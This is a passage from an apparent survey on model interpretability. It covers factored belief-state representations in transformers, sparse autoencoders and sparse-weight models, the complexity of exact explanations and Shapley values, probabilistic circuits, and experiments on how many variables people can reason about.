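- *Varying one latent factor*: they kept the symbols of four processes fixed, varied the fifth, and recorded the directions in which the vectors moved. The five sets of directions had 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so they overlapped only slightly.

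The separation starts in the vectors the model assigns to tokens, before the first layer. After training, these vectors varied in only about 12 directions, two for each three-symbol alphabet and three for each four-symbol alphabet.

Results were similar when the transformer's residual stream had 480 dimensions instead of 120, and when training sequences had 33 or 101 tokens instead of 8. Widening the residual stream tested whether the main transformer used the factored form only because the full joint representation didn't fit in 120 dimensions.

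In a second experiment, the five processes formed a chain in which the symbols of earlier processes affected how later ones changed. The latent factors were now correlated but still conditionally independent given the tokens, because each token reveals all five symbols. The transformer again needed about ten dimensions.

Words in real text rarely give this much information. In a third experiment, Shai and colleagues replaced some tokens with random ones. If a token fits badly with what earlier tokens show about one process, it is more likely to be random, which makes it weaker evidence about the other four processes too. The latent factors therefore become dependent, and the factored representation loses information. With 20% random tokens, the transformer's representation still stayed close to the factored form. At every noise level up to 50%, the representation shrank to about ten dimensions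 within a few hundred training steps, and at the higher levels it later expanded.

Shai and colleagues conclude that transformers are biased towards factored representations, even when these make predictions worse. A more general explanation may be that training first learns whatever reduces the error most, which here is the separate belief states. The dimensions would then grow in the same order without any preference for separate parts.

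Recurrent networks gave similar but less clear results. A simple network with 32 hidden units needed about 10 dimensions, and one with 64 units needed about 16, both far fewer than a joint representation would need.

### Agents that react to each other

Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, extended this work to processes that influence each other in both directions. They define an agent as a simple machine that receives a symbol, updates its memory partly at random and produces another symbol. Each agent's output is the other's input, and the token sequence contains the symbols of both. If the two memories are independent at the start, they remain independent given those symbols, despite the feedback.

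The paper also proves that two agents in a loop can generate any process with two sequences of symbols, but this description saves many dimensions only if the agents' memories are small.

In trained transformers, a linear formula recovered the belief states of both agents almost perfectly. To test whether the networks used this information, Ehrlich and colleagues replaced the part of the residual stream for one agent with the corresponding part from a different sequence. The predictions moved about 98% of the way to those that the new belief state implies, but such replacements did not work well for some of the processes they tried.

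In a test of larger groups, agents form a ring and each passes its symbol to the next, as in the game of telephone. Each agent has three memory states and three possible symbols, which gives nine combinations. For five agents, a joint representation has 9⁵ − 1 = 59,048 dimensions and a factored one has 40. Most of these dimensions account for little of the variance. A joint representation needs 124 directions to capture 95% of the variance, about 11 times as many as the transformers used. The number they used was within one of the prediction for a factored representation.

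The reduction in dimensions can disappear if the data leave out one agent's symbols. For another pair of agents, the exact belief states have 8 dimensions with the full sequence and about 22 with only one agent's symbols. Transformers trained on the full sequences used 16 directions on average, twice as many as the theory requires, and those trained on one agent's symbols used 27. The partial sequences are harder to split into parts even though they contain less. Ordinary text resembles them because it also omits much of what produced it.

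Ehrlich and colleagues also warn that counting directions by their variance cannot detect features in superposition, so their evidence for separate parts relies on the regressions and replacements as well as the counts.

### Transformers trained on data from Bayesian networks

If the data come from a Bayesian network, a model can save effort by predicting each variable from its parents alone. Cao, He and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Simulate MLE for Sequence Generation in Bayesian Networks*, tested whether transformers learn to do this. They kept the graph fixed during training but changed its probability tables from task to task. In each task, the transformer received 100 complete cases generated from the same tables and had to predict the next variable in a new case.

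One way to make the prediction is to count outcomes in earlier cases that match the new one. The sixth variable in a chain has five variables before it, but only one of them is its parent. If all the variables are binary, matching on all five divides 100 cases among 32 combinations, which leaves about three examples of each. Matching on the parent alone leaves about 50 examples of each of its two values, if they are equally common.

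Cao and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can predict a variable from counts that use only its parents. The first layer removes every variable except the one to be predicted and its parents. The second gives almost all its attention to the cases where the parents have the same values as in the current case, and averages their outcomes.

They then trained six-layer transformers on a chain, a tree and a more general graph, adding the variables one at a time. The transformers were about as accurate as counting with the true parents, and for variables late in the order they needed fewer cases than counting with all the earlier variables. But transformers trained with only 5 or 10 cases per task failed on a variable whose parents had parents of their own.

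The evidence that the transformers learned the graph is indirect, because Cao and colleagues measured predictions and not internal vectors. Counting also gives no prediction when no earlier cases match, whereas a transformer can fall back on patterns from its training. Some of the transformers' advantage over counting with all the variables may therefore be unrelated to the graph.

*Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes* (Mohammadpour and Franke, 2026) tested conditional independence more directly. The data consist of groups of three tokens in random order, one for a parent and one for each of its two children. The parent is positive or negative with equal probability, and each child matches it with a probability of 70%, 80% or 90%, depending on which of three sets of symbols the group uses. The researchers trained 45 transformers with 4,051 parameters each.

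If the children are independent given the parent, a model that has received the parent and one child should predict the other child from the parent alone. When Mohammadpour and Franke changed the first child's value, the prediction changed by no more than the model's usual error. Changing the parent's value shifted 56% of the probability on average, close to the correct 60%.

When the parent comes last, the model has to infer it from the children. If each child matches the parent 80% of the time, the probability of a positive parent is 80% given one positive child and 94% given two. Each positive child adds 1.39 to the log-odds and each negative child subtracts 1.39, as in naive Bayes, so one of each cancel out.

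The transformers perform this addition in an unexpected way. The attention layer averages the vectors of the two children, so the part that represents the parent's value is the same after one positive child as after two. The vectors also contain parts that identify each variable, and these partly cancel in the average, so the whole vector is shorter after two children. A final step rescales every vector to a standard size, which makes the part that represents the parent's value larger after two positive children than after one. Before the rescaling, that part shows which way the evidence points but not how strong it is.

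Mohammadpour and Franke also checked whether this procedure works on new cases. For one set of symbols, they never trained the model to predict the parent after both children. Its predictions in this case favoured the right value but were not confident enough, and the error was about ten times the overall average. When they moved the vector along the direction for the parent's value, the predictions for the parent and the missing child changed together, as Bayes' rule requires.

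These models learned that the children are independent of each other given the parent, but they could not have learned that the parent causes the children, because a chain with the parent in the middle would fit the data equally well.

Oko, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *A Statistical Theory of Contrastive Pre-training and Multimodal Generative AI*, obtained related results for larger structures. In their artificial data, an image and its caption are the leaves of two trees with a shared root. *Belief propagation*, in which each variable sends its neighbours a summary of the evidence it has received, gives exact results on a tree. They proved that transformers can approximate belief propagation efficiently, and the transformers they trained behaved much like it even on data unlike their training data.

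### Sparse autoencoders

Nobody knows the full hidden structure of ordinary text, so researchers cannot compare a language model's vectors with the correct belief states. They have to look for parts without knowing in advance what these are. A common tool is the sparse autoencoder, mentioned earlier. It computes the feature values fᵢ from a vector x inside the model and then rebuilds the vector from them:

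f = ReLU(Wx + b), x̂ = Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and dᵢ is a direction of length one for feature i. Training adjusts the weights W, the intercepts b and the directions to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ

The first term is the error in the rebuilt vector, and the second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero. A higher λ leaves fewer features nonzero but makes the error larger.

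The earlier code with three features in two units shows how such an error can arise. Suppose an autoencoder has found the right three directions and uses the readings in that table as its feature values. It rebuilds the vector perfectly when only A is present. When A and B are both present, it reads 0.5 for each, and the rebuilt vector has half the correct length. The missing part is 25% of the squared length. In a language model, the part the features leave out can still affect the output, so an explanation based on the features alone may be incomplete.

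Belief states may also be a poor match for this method. A belief state over three hidden states occupies two dimensions, and both coordinates are usually non-zero. Shai and colleagues suggest this may help explain why some features of sparse autoencoders are active much of the time. They also dispute the assumption that every concept would have its own perpendicular direction if the model had enough dimensions. In their experiments, vectors within one latent factor's subspace overlapped even in models with plenty of unused dimensions, because the vectors represented similar predictions.

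### Training with sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model that is easier to split from the start. In a *weight-sparse transformer*, training forces most weights to be exactly zero. One way is to set all but the largest weights to zero after each update. Each unit then has few parents, which makes it possible to trace a prediction through the network.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) compares sparse and dense models that predict text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, the researchers removed as much of the model as they could while keeping its ability to do the task. The remaining *circuits* were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Deleting a circuit while leaving the rest of the network intact severely impaired the model on that task, so the circuit was necessary as well as sufficient. A circuit reproduces the model's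 behaviour only approximately. The researchers could make it as accurate as they wanted, but only by including more connections.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It found that a substantial share of the non-zero weights in sparse models could be explained individually, a far larger share than in dense models. The paper reports that the sparse models retain some ability to model language, which is a weaker claim than matching the best dense models.

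A sparse model is also different from the dense model people use, so understanding the sparse one doesn't explain the dense one. To connect them, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* trains a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with linear maps that translate between their internal vectors. Training requires predictions to remain good when some layers come from one model and some from the other. Any error in the translation adds to the circuit's error.

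### Splitting the weights of an existing model

*Parameter decomposition* works on an ordinary model without retraining it. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces that each read one direction and write to one direction. A matrix that turns 768 numbers into 3,072 has about 2.4 million weights, but a single piece needs only 3,840 numbers. The method also estimates how important each piece is for each input. While training the pieces, it randomly weakens those that seem unimportant and penalises any change in the model's output.

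*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests the method on small networks whose correct pieces are known. The result depends on how strongly training penalises the use of many pieces. If the penalty is too low, several pieces are used for one feature. If it is too high, the method splits a part that should stay whole into about one piece per feature, and the pieces no longer reproduce the network's output well. Researchers can recognise these mistakes in the small networks, but they don't know the correct pieces of a language model, so the number they find there may partly reflect the penalty they chose.

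*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) applies parameter decomposition to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. The method could split the model's 24 weight matrices into up to 38,912 pieces, but only about 10,000 had any noticeable importance. On average, 205 of these (2.1%) were active at each position in a text. This is a large reduction, but 205 pieces are still many more than a person can consider at once. A shorter list is also useful only if the model gives nearly the same output without the other pieces, so the count has to be read together with the error.

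### Separate features can still be dependent

These methods split vectors or weight matrices into sums, which does not factorise the joint distribution of the features. If a model stores a student's intelligence and test score in perpendicular directions, we can change one without changing the other. But intelligent students tend to get high scores, so the two values remain correlated across students. The latent factors in Shai and colleagues' chain experiment were correlated in the same way.

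A sparse autoencoder can create dependence that was not in the data. Suppose concepts A and B are independent, each appears in 10% of texts, and their vectors are perpendicular and have length one. With one feature for each concept, the sparsity penalty is 2λ when both appear. A single feature pointing along the diagonal could rebuild the same vector with a value of 1.41, which lowers the penalty to 1.41λ. The best solution therefore has three features, for A alone, B alone and both together. The first two are each active in 9% of texts but never in the same text, whereas independent features with those frequencies would be active together in 0.8% of texts.

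A list of features therefore provides the variables for a joint distribution but not its factors.

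## How hard is it to compute an exact explanation for each kind of model?

We can also compare models by how much computation it takes to answer exact questions about their decisions. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) use this idea to define interpretability in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*. For a given question, one class of models is more interpretable than another if answering the question is a strictly easier kind of computational problem for the first class.

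### Three questions about a loan

Suppose a lender gives 4 points for a steady job, 3 for owning a home, 2 for savings and 1 for a guarantor, and approves any loan with at least 5 points. This is a linear model with a threshold. An applicant with a job, a home and a guarantor but no savings has 8 points, so the lender approves the loan. Barceló and colleagues study three main questions about such a decision:

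- *What is the smallest change that flips it?* Without the job, the applicant would have 4 points and the lender would refuse, so one change is enough.
- *What is the smallest set of features that fixes it?* The job and the home give 7 points whatever the other features are. A set that guarantees the decision in this way is a *sufficient reason*. No single feature is enough here, so the smallest sufficient reason has two features.
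- *How many completions keep it?* A completion fills in the features that we leave open. If we fix only the job, the other three features have eight combinations, and seven of them lead to approval.

With 30 features, there are over a billion combinations to try. For a linear model, we can answer the first two questions in at most 30 steps each, after ranking the features by how much each one supports the decision. To flip the decision, we change features from the top of the ranking until the outcome changes. To fix the decision in place, we hold features constant from the top until the outcome would stay the same whatever values the others took.

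### Linear models, trees and networks

Some questions about a model's decisions are NP-hard, as is exact inference in Bayesian networks. This means they are at least as hard as every puzzle whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A *counting problem* is the task of finding how many solutions a puzzle has, and the hardest counting problems, called *#P-complete*, are probably even harder.

Barceló and colleagues obtained the following results. "Easy" means that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

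| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the smallest change | easy | easy | NP-complete |
| Check a given sufficient reason | easy | easy | coNP-complete |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | easy | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Count the completions | #P-complete | easy | #P-complete |

A yes answer to a coNP-complete problem requires proof that no counterexample exists. A Σ₂ᵖ-complete problem probably remains hard even for a machine that could solve any NP-complete problem instantly.

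Computing an exact explanation for a network is hard because networks can compute any logical formula. For inputs of 0 or 1, the unit ReLU(x + y − 1) outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise, and similar units compute "or" and "not". We can therefore build a network that outputs 1 if its inputs describe a school timetable without clashes and 0 otherwise. Checking whether any change to an invalid timetable would flip this network's output means checking whether a valid timetable exists.

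In a decision tree, the path that a case follows is always a sufficient reason, but it may not be the smallest. Suppose a tree for the loan rule tests savings, then the job, then the home. The applicant's path contains all three features, although the job and the home are enough. We can drop unnecessary features one at a time until all the remaining ones are needed, but the result depends on the order in which we drop them and may not be the smallest sufficient set. Counting is easy for a tree because every case ends at exactly one leaf, so we can count the cases at each leaf and add the counts.

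For a linear model, counting the completions means counting the sets of numbers whose sum reaches a threshold. This is easier than the table suggests. If 50 features have whole-number weights between 0 and 100, there are at most 5,001 possible totals, and a computer can tally how many combinations produce each one. Exact counting is hard only when the weights have so many digits that nearly every combination has its own total. Even then, Barceló and colleagues show that an efficient method can approximate the count as closely as we like. Under standard assumptions, neither shortcut is available for multilayer networks.

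### Combining simple models

An *ensemble* combines the votes of several models. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) shows that ensembles of trees or of linear models are as hard as multilayer networks on all four questions in the table, even if every model in the ensemble is tiny.

The number of members matters more, and its effect depends on their type. With a few trees, most questions are still manageable because we can check every combination of one leaf from each tree. Three trees with 100 leaves each have at most a million combinations, while 100 such trees can have up to 10²⁰⁰. But two linear models are already intractable. Suppose a loan applicant must pass two rules, one requiring at least 5 points and the other at most 5. Only applicants with exactly 5 points pass both. Finding such an applicant means finding numbers that add up to a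 given total, which is NP-complete when there are many long numbers.

The additive models from the pneumonia study combine curves by adding them instead of voting. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz (2025) find that how hard these models are to explain depends on what values the features can take. If each feature has a short, fixed list of values, we can calculate the curve at every value and treat the model much like a linear one, whatever produced the curves. If a feature can take any number and its curve is a neural network, even finding the curve's highest and lowest points can be hard. Smooth curves made of simple polynomials avoid this problem.

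Even for additive classifiers with short lists of values, it is hard to determine whether a feature ever affects a decision. In the loan example, suppose the job is worth 4 points, the home and the savings 2 each, the guarantor 1, and the threshold is 6. The guarantor could change the decision only if the other features gave exactly 5 points, but their total is always even, so the guarantor never matters despite its non-zero weight. This is easy to see with four features, but in general the problem is coNP-complete.

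### When we only want short explanations

Hardness results describe the worst case, but people usually want short explanations, which *parameterised complexity* takes into account. Trying every combination of at most *k* changes to *n* features takes on the order of nᵏ steps, or about 10¹⁵ for five changes to 1,000 features. A problem is *fixed-parameter tractable* if some method can solve it in a time that grows explosively only with *k*. For example, a method that took 2ᵏ · n steps would need 32,000 for the same search.

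*Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (Ordyniak, Paesani et al., 2025) applies this approach to decision trees and rule-based models. A *decision set* is an unordered collection of if-then rules with a default decision. It looks at least as readable as a tree, but finding a small change that flips its decision is probably not fixed-parameter tractable in the size of the change. Suppose a lender refuses anyone who lacks both a job and savings, both savings and a home, or both a home and a job. An applicant with none of the three triggers every rule. To flip the decision, a change must stop all three rules from applying, which takes at least two of the missing features. With hundreds of overlapping rules, finding the smallest set of changes that does this is a classic hard problem.

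The same approach distinguishes shallow networks from deep ones, whereas the table puts even networks with only a few layers in the hardest classes. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest change is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36. Their proof limits the precision of the weights and relies on an unproven assumption about parameterised problems.

A nearest-neighbour classifier has no fitted parameters, because it copies the label of the most similar stored examples. According to *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors* (2025), finding the smallest sufficient reason for binary data is NP-complete with one neighbour. It is Σ₂ᵖ-complete with three or more neighbours, as it is for a multilayer network.

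A *probabilistic sufficient reason* allows a small risk of error, since it only has to preserve the decision for most values of the other features. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) notes that such reasons are also hard to find for tree ensembles and neural networks.

### Finding circuits inside a network

Researchers who study the inside of a network look for small circuits, as in the experiments with weight-sparse transformers. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) analyses this search in multilayer networks, which transformers use as their feed-forward layers. One version of the problem is to find a set of units, no larger than a given size, that on its own produces the same output as the whole network for a given input.

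Many versions of this problem are NP-hard, and some are harder. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks, and Adolfi and colleagues also rule out several kinds of efficient approximation. People can still find useful circuits by trial and error, but under standard assumptions no efficient method is guaranteed to find the smallest circuit in every network.

It is easier to find a circuit that works but may include unnecessary units. We can remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back, so we know that at least that unit is necessary. Adolfi and colleagues call such a circuit *quasi-minimal* and prove that an efficient algorithm can find one. But a circuit that works for known inputs can fail on new ones, and finding one that works for every possible input is a different problem. They suggest that this difference helps explain why circuits that look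 faithful in experiments sometimes turn out not to be.

### Shapley values can be hard for logistic regression

The Shapley value, used earlier to divide the parcel's delay among its features, requires the model's output for all 2ᵈ subsets of *d* features. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes the exact calculation as generally infeasible above 20 features. Some models allow a faster exact calculation, and *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (Van den Broeck, Lykov and colleagues, 2020) identifies which ones do when a missing feature is handled by averaging the prediction over its possible values.

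They first assume that the features are independent. In that case, calculating Shapley values is exactly as hard as calculating the model's average prediction. One direction is simple, because the Shapley values add up to the prediction minus the average. The other direction uses a trick with polynomials. Suppose that all *n* features are binary and equal 1 in the case we want to explain. Let vₖ be the sum of the average predictions over all ways of fixing *k* features at 1. For any positive number z, we can raise each feature's probability of being 1 from p to (p + z)/(1 + z) and calculate the new average prediction, E_z. Then:

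v₀ + v₁z + v₂z² + … + vₙzⁿ = (1 + z)ⁿ · E_z

Calculating the average for n + 1 values of z gives enough equations to solve for every vₖ, and the Shapley values follow from these sums. For one feature out of 20, this takes 40 averages instead of going through the 524,288 subsets of the other 19.

The method is fast only if each average is fast to calculate. This is true for linear regressions and decision trees, but not for a logistic regression that outputs a probability. Van den Broeck and colleagues prove that this average is #P-hard to calculate even if all combinations of feature values are equally likely. When the weights are large, the probability is close to 0 or 1 for most combinations, so the average is nearly the share of combinations above the threshold. Calculating the average is then much like counting completions.

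The result depends on whether the output is expressed as log-odds or as a probability. The recruiter's formula for the log-odds of high intelligence adds 4.33 for a high test score, and 27.5% of students get one. If we treat score and grade as independent, the Shapley value of a high score on the log-odds scale is 4.33 × (1 − 0.275) = 3.14, however many other features the model has. On the probability scale, the value depends on all the other features at once, and there is no such formula.

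How an ensemble combines its outputs also affects the difficulty, for a similar reason. Shapley values are easy to compute for a forest that averages its trees' outputs, because they are the averages of the trees' own Shapley values, but they are intractable for a forest that takes a majority vote.

Computing an exact explanation becomes hard for almost any model when the features are dependent. Van den Broeck and colleagues show that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard when the data follow a naive Bayes distribution, even for a model that only copies the value of one variable. Computing them is also #P-hard when the distribution is a table of real cases.

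Later work found easier cases by changing how the method treats missing features. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, compare three versions:

- *Conditional* Shapley values average over the missing features given the known ones, as Van den Broeck and colleagues do.
- *Interventional* values draw the missing features without regard to the known ones.
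- *Baseline* values replace missing features with fixed reference values.

For linear regressions, decision trees and forests that average their trees' predictions, the interventional and baseline versions can be computed in polynomial time, even if the features follow a hidden Markov model. The interventional version is fast because it ignores dependencies between known and missing features, so it has the same weakness as partial dependence plots when features are correlated. For neural networks, even the baseline version is intractable in general. One alternative is to compute provable upper and lower bounds on the exact values, which is the aim of *Verified SHAP* (2026).

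### Where the two measures disagree

Complexity theory and the measure based on joint distributions both rank multilayer networks as the hardest models, but they disagree about simpler ones. The measure ranks a linear model as simpler than a decision tree, because a linear model has no interactions in its score and a tree can have high-order interactions. In complexity theory, neither is easier to explain on every question. Finding the smallest sufficient reason is easier for a linear model, while counting is easier for a tree.

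Parity is easy to explain exactly, even though the joint distribution of 20 coins and their parity doesn't split into smaller factors. A *decision diagram*, which is a tree whose branches can merge again, can represent parity with 39 tests, because after each coin it only has to distinguish an even count from an odd one. We can read off the answers to all the questions in the table. Changing any one coin flips the result, the only sufficient reason contains all 20 coins, and if at least one coin is open, half of the completions have an even count. Exact conditional Shapley values are hard to compute for naive Bayes, even though it has only one- and two-variable factors and a treewidth of 1.

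Small factors make it fast to calculate an average or a conditional probability. But a Shapley value combines a huge number of these, one for each subset of the features, and factorisation doesn't necessarily provide a way to get the sum without calculating every term.

Complexity theory also has a limitation that counting variables avoids, because it measures how quickly the work grows with a model's size rather than how hard a particular model is to explain. A tree with a million leaves therefore counts as easy, although nobody could read it. A network with ten binary inputs belongs to a hard class, but a computer can explain it by checking all 1,024 cases. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking depends on the choice of questions and don't claim it captures what people find understandable.

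### Deep models with exact answers

A *probabilistic circuit* is a deep model of a joint distribution that remains easy to calculate with. It has three kinds of node:

- An *input node* gives the probability of a value of one variable.
- A *product node* multiplies the results of nodes that involve separate sets of variables.
- A *sum node* takes a weighted average of nodes that involve the same variables.

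For example, we can write the joint distribution of grade and test score in the student network as a circuit with one sum node and two product nodes. One product node, with weight 0.3, describes highly intelligent students, and the other, with weight 0.7, describes the rest. We leave a variable out by setting its input nodes to 1.

| Probability | Highly intelligent | Others | Sum node |
|---|---|---|---|
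| Grade A and high score | 0.74 × 0.80 = 0.592 | 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.010 | 0.3 × 0.592 + 0.7 × 0.010 = 0.185 |
| High score | 1 × 0.80 = 0.80 | 1 × 0.05 = 0.05 | 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 0.275 |

Each row takes one pass through the circuit. Dividing the first result by the second gives a 67% chance of an A after a high score, the same as in the original network.

Setting inputs to 1 works because product nodes never combine two nodes that involve the same variable. If a product node multiplied two input nodes for the test score, each with an 80% chance of a high score, its output would be 0.64 for a high score and 0.04 for a low score. The correct total would be 0.68, but setting both inputs to 1 would give 1.

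This small circuit is a naive Bayes model with intelligence as a latent variable. A deep circuit replaces its inputs with further sums and products, but computing a marginal probability still takes one pass, so depth alone doesn't prevent exact calculation. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (2026) points out that marginal and conditional probabilities are generally hard to compute for models built on neural networks. Exact conditional Shapley values are still NP-hard to compute for data that follow a circuit's distribution, because circuits can represent naive Bayes models. A circuit's sum nodes also act as latent variables, and the definition of a circuit doesn't give these variables a meaning that a reader could name.

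### How accurate are probabilistic circuits?

On tabular data, circuits compete well at generating realistic records but less well at prediction. *Joint Classification and Generation on Tabular Data* (d'Hondt, Kwolek and colleagues, 2026) compares models that can both classify cases and generate new ones, on 29 datasets. A probabilistic circuit was the best of these models when little computing power was available, and TabICL, a transformer trained in advance on many artificial tables, was the best when there was more. Transformers of this kind were the strongest classifiers, while the circuit and *diffusion models*, which generate data by gradually removing noise, were the best generators for large tables. d'Hondt and colleagues also cite a study in which a circuit matched or outperformed diffusion models on standard tests with a fraction of the computing power.

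*The Expressivity Boundary of Probabilistic Circuits* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that circuits still lag behind transformers at predicting text. One reason is that sum nodes average probabilities, and an average can't exceed its largest component. If two components each give a word a 90% chance, so does any weighted average of them. Adding their log-odds instead, as naive Bayes does with independent evidence, would give 98.8%. Zhao and colleagues find that using log-probabilities for the circuit's predictions substantially narrows the gap with transformers.

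They also prove that circuits can represent more distributions if their product nodes don't all have to follow one shared scheme for dividing the variables, but training these more flexible circuits effectively is still an open problem.

Circuits can also complement a neural network. Some language models predict several tokens at once and treat them as independent. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are equally likely, such a model produces "New Angeles" or "Los York" half of the time. *Breaking the Factorization Barrier in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) combines the network's separate predictions with a probabilistic circuit that represents dependencies between the tokens. The network's part is a product of one-token factors, so it splits along with the circuit's product nodes, and exact calculations on the combined model remain efficient.

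## Do people understand small or factorised models better?

A computer can check all 1,024 cases of a small network, but no person would attempt this, because limited memory and attention restrict people to much smaller problems than a computer can handle. Some experiments measure how many variables a person can relate at once. Others give people a small or a large model and compare how well they use it.

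### How many variables can people combine?

In *How many variables can humans process?*, Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005) used statistical interactions to find the limit. They recruited 30 academic staff and graduate students in psychology and computer science, all experienced in reading such data. Each problem showed bar charts of made-up data on an everyday topic, such as cake preferences, next to an incomplete description. Participants completed the description by choosing the wording that matched the charts.

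An example in the same style, with ratings out of ten:

| Cake | Fresh | Frozen | Preference for fresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iced chocolate | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Iced carrot | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Plain chocolate | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Plain carrot | 7 | 5 | 2 |

The preference for fresh cakes grows by two points from chocolate to carrot if the cakes are iced, and by one point if they are plain. The three-way interaction is the difference between these two increases, which is one point. To find a four-way interaction, the reader has to calculate the same difference from a second table, say for shop-bought cakes, and compare the two results. Each extra variable doubles the number of bars and adds another layer of differences.

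More bars would make a problem harder even without a higher-order interaction, so Halford and colleagues compared a three-way interaction with a pair of two-way interactions that also had eight bars in total.

Accuracy and speed both fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions. The University of Queensland's *How much information is too much information?* (2005), a press release about the study, quotes a typical remark about the four-way problems: "Everything fell apart and I had to go back." On five-way interactions, participants did no better than chance.

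The limit of four applies only to the features. The joint distribution also includes the outcome, here the rating, so a four-way interaction corresponds to a factor with five variables. The largest factor in the student network has three. Most of the interactions that SPEX found in language models involved fewer than five inputs, so a person might be able to understand each one separately, though not a list of several hundred.

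How well people understand a graph depends on its type as well as the number of variables. In an experiment reported by Nadia Ali, a significant proportion of people shown relationships among three variables in line graphs misread them or could not interpret them, while people shown bar graphs did not make these errors. *Expert interpretation of bar and line graphs* (Peebles and Ali, 2015) found that the format does not affect experts in the same way as novices. Halford and colleagues used bar charts and experienced readers, so trouble reading the graphs probably doesn't explain their result. People with less practice may reach their limit with fewer variables.

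### Breaking a problem into steps

Mathematicians routinely work with five dimensions by writing equations and solving them one step at a time, so Halford's conclusion in the press release that people could not understand a five-dimensional world goes too far. The experiment was designed to make working step by step difficult, since a reader can't interpret a four-way interaction without considering all four variables together.

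*Planning Following Stroke*, which applies Halford's theory to patients' planning, describes two ways around the limit. *Segmentation* splits a task into smaller steps that a person can do one after another. *Chunking* combines several variables into one. For example, speed is a relation between distance and time, but a driver can read it off a dial as a single number. The driver then loses access to the relation, because the dial doesn't show how the speed would change if the same distance took longer.

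A factorised distribution makes segmentation possible. The student network has five variables, but calculating the overall chance of a strong letter by variable elimination never involves more than three at once. This suggests that treewidth matters for people as well as computers. Exact calculation in the 30 by 30 grid creates tables with 31 variables, far more than anyone can relate at once.

Chunking resembles adding a latent variable. A dial that combines many inputs into one number helps a driver because it measures something familiar. A hidden unit also combines many inputs into one number, but a reader can't use that number in the same way without knowing what it stands for.

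*Separating Cognitive Capacity from Knowledge* (Halford, Cowan and Andrews, 2007) distinguishes how many items people can keep in mind from how many relations between items they can reason about, and proposes that the two limits are linked. These limits roughly correspond to the two parts of the measure. A regression with 50 separate effects has too many items to keep in mind, and a five-way interaction has too many relations to reason about.

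Du and Sun (2022), in *Generating distant analogies facilitates relational integration*, gave 220 students only pairwise comparisons, such as B < G, G > K and B < K, and asked them to list the letters in descending order without notes. The students scored 9.66 out of 10 with three letters and 9.52 with four. The drop was statistically significant but tiny, possibly because a person can build the order one letter at a time without having to consider all four together. But the task was easy and had no time limit, so its scores are not directly comparable with those for interactions.

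Du and Sun also found that students who warmed up by completing analogies between distant subjects, such as a furnace that burns coal and a stomach that digests food, did better at relational tasks, including learning what a statistical interaction is. How much a person can understand therefore depends partly on preparation, which a count of variables does not measure.

### Two features or eight

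Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested people on an actual prediction model in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*. In four experiments, 3,800 participants recruited online estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with the help of a linear regression. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance.

The researchers varied whether the model used two features (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and whether people saw its coefficients or saw it as a black box. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment. For the apartments in the main comparison, both models gave the same prediction after rounding to the nearest $100,000, so any difference in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

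For each apartment in the first experiment, people guessed the model's prediction, then saw it, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients predicted its output best. This supports the part of the measure that counts variables.

In the first two experiments, people who saw all the coefficients of the eight-feature model were worse at predicting the model's output than people who saw none. They also made the least accurate estimates of the prices. The researchers noticed this pattern only after the experiments, so it is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance, but it appeared in both experiments.

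The eight-feature model was not easy to use, even though it has no interactions between features. But because both models were additive, the experiment provides little evidence about whether factorisation helps. A fair test would compare models with the same number of features and different orders of interaction.

Part of the difficulty may come from correlations between features rather than the number of features. The eight-feature model had a negative coefficient for the total number of rooms, to correct for the rooms already counted as bedrooms and bathrooms. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people may have found this confusing or thought it was a mistake. As with suppressor variables, the coefficient makes sense only to someone who knows how the features vary together.

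How well people understand a model may depend more on the number of operations than on the number of parameters. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches* (2021), a survey, cites a study in which models became less interpretable as the number of operations increased. Predicting the output of the two-feature regression takes two multiplications and two additions, while the eight-feature model takes eight of each. A model can have many parameters but need few operations for each prediction, as in Lipton's example of a large decision tree with short paths.

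### Predicting a model and noticing its mistakes

Both apartment models add $350,000 for every bathroom, which works well for ordinary apartments. But the models lack an interaction between bathrooms and bedrooms, which makes them easy to read but means they add the same amount per bathroom however many bedrooms there are. They therefore overprice a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms, adding $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms even if only one person lives there.

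In the first two experiments, people who could see the coefficients corrected the model's overpricing of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw a black box, even though we might expect the coefficients to help them notice the error.

| Experiment | Participants | What was new | Effect of seeing the coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Smaller corrections |
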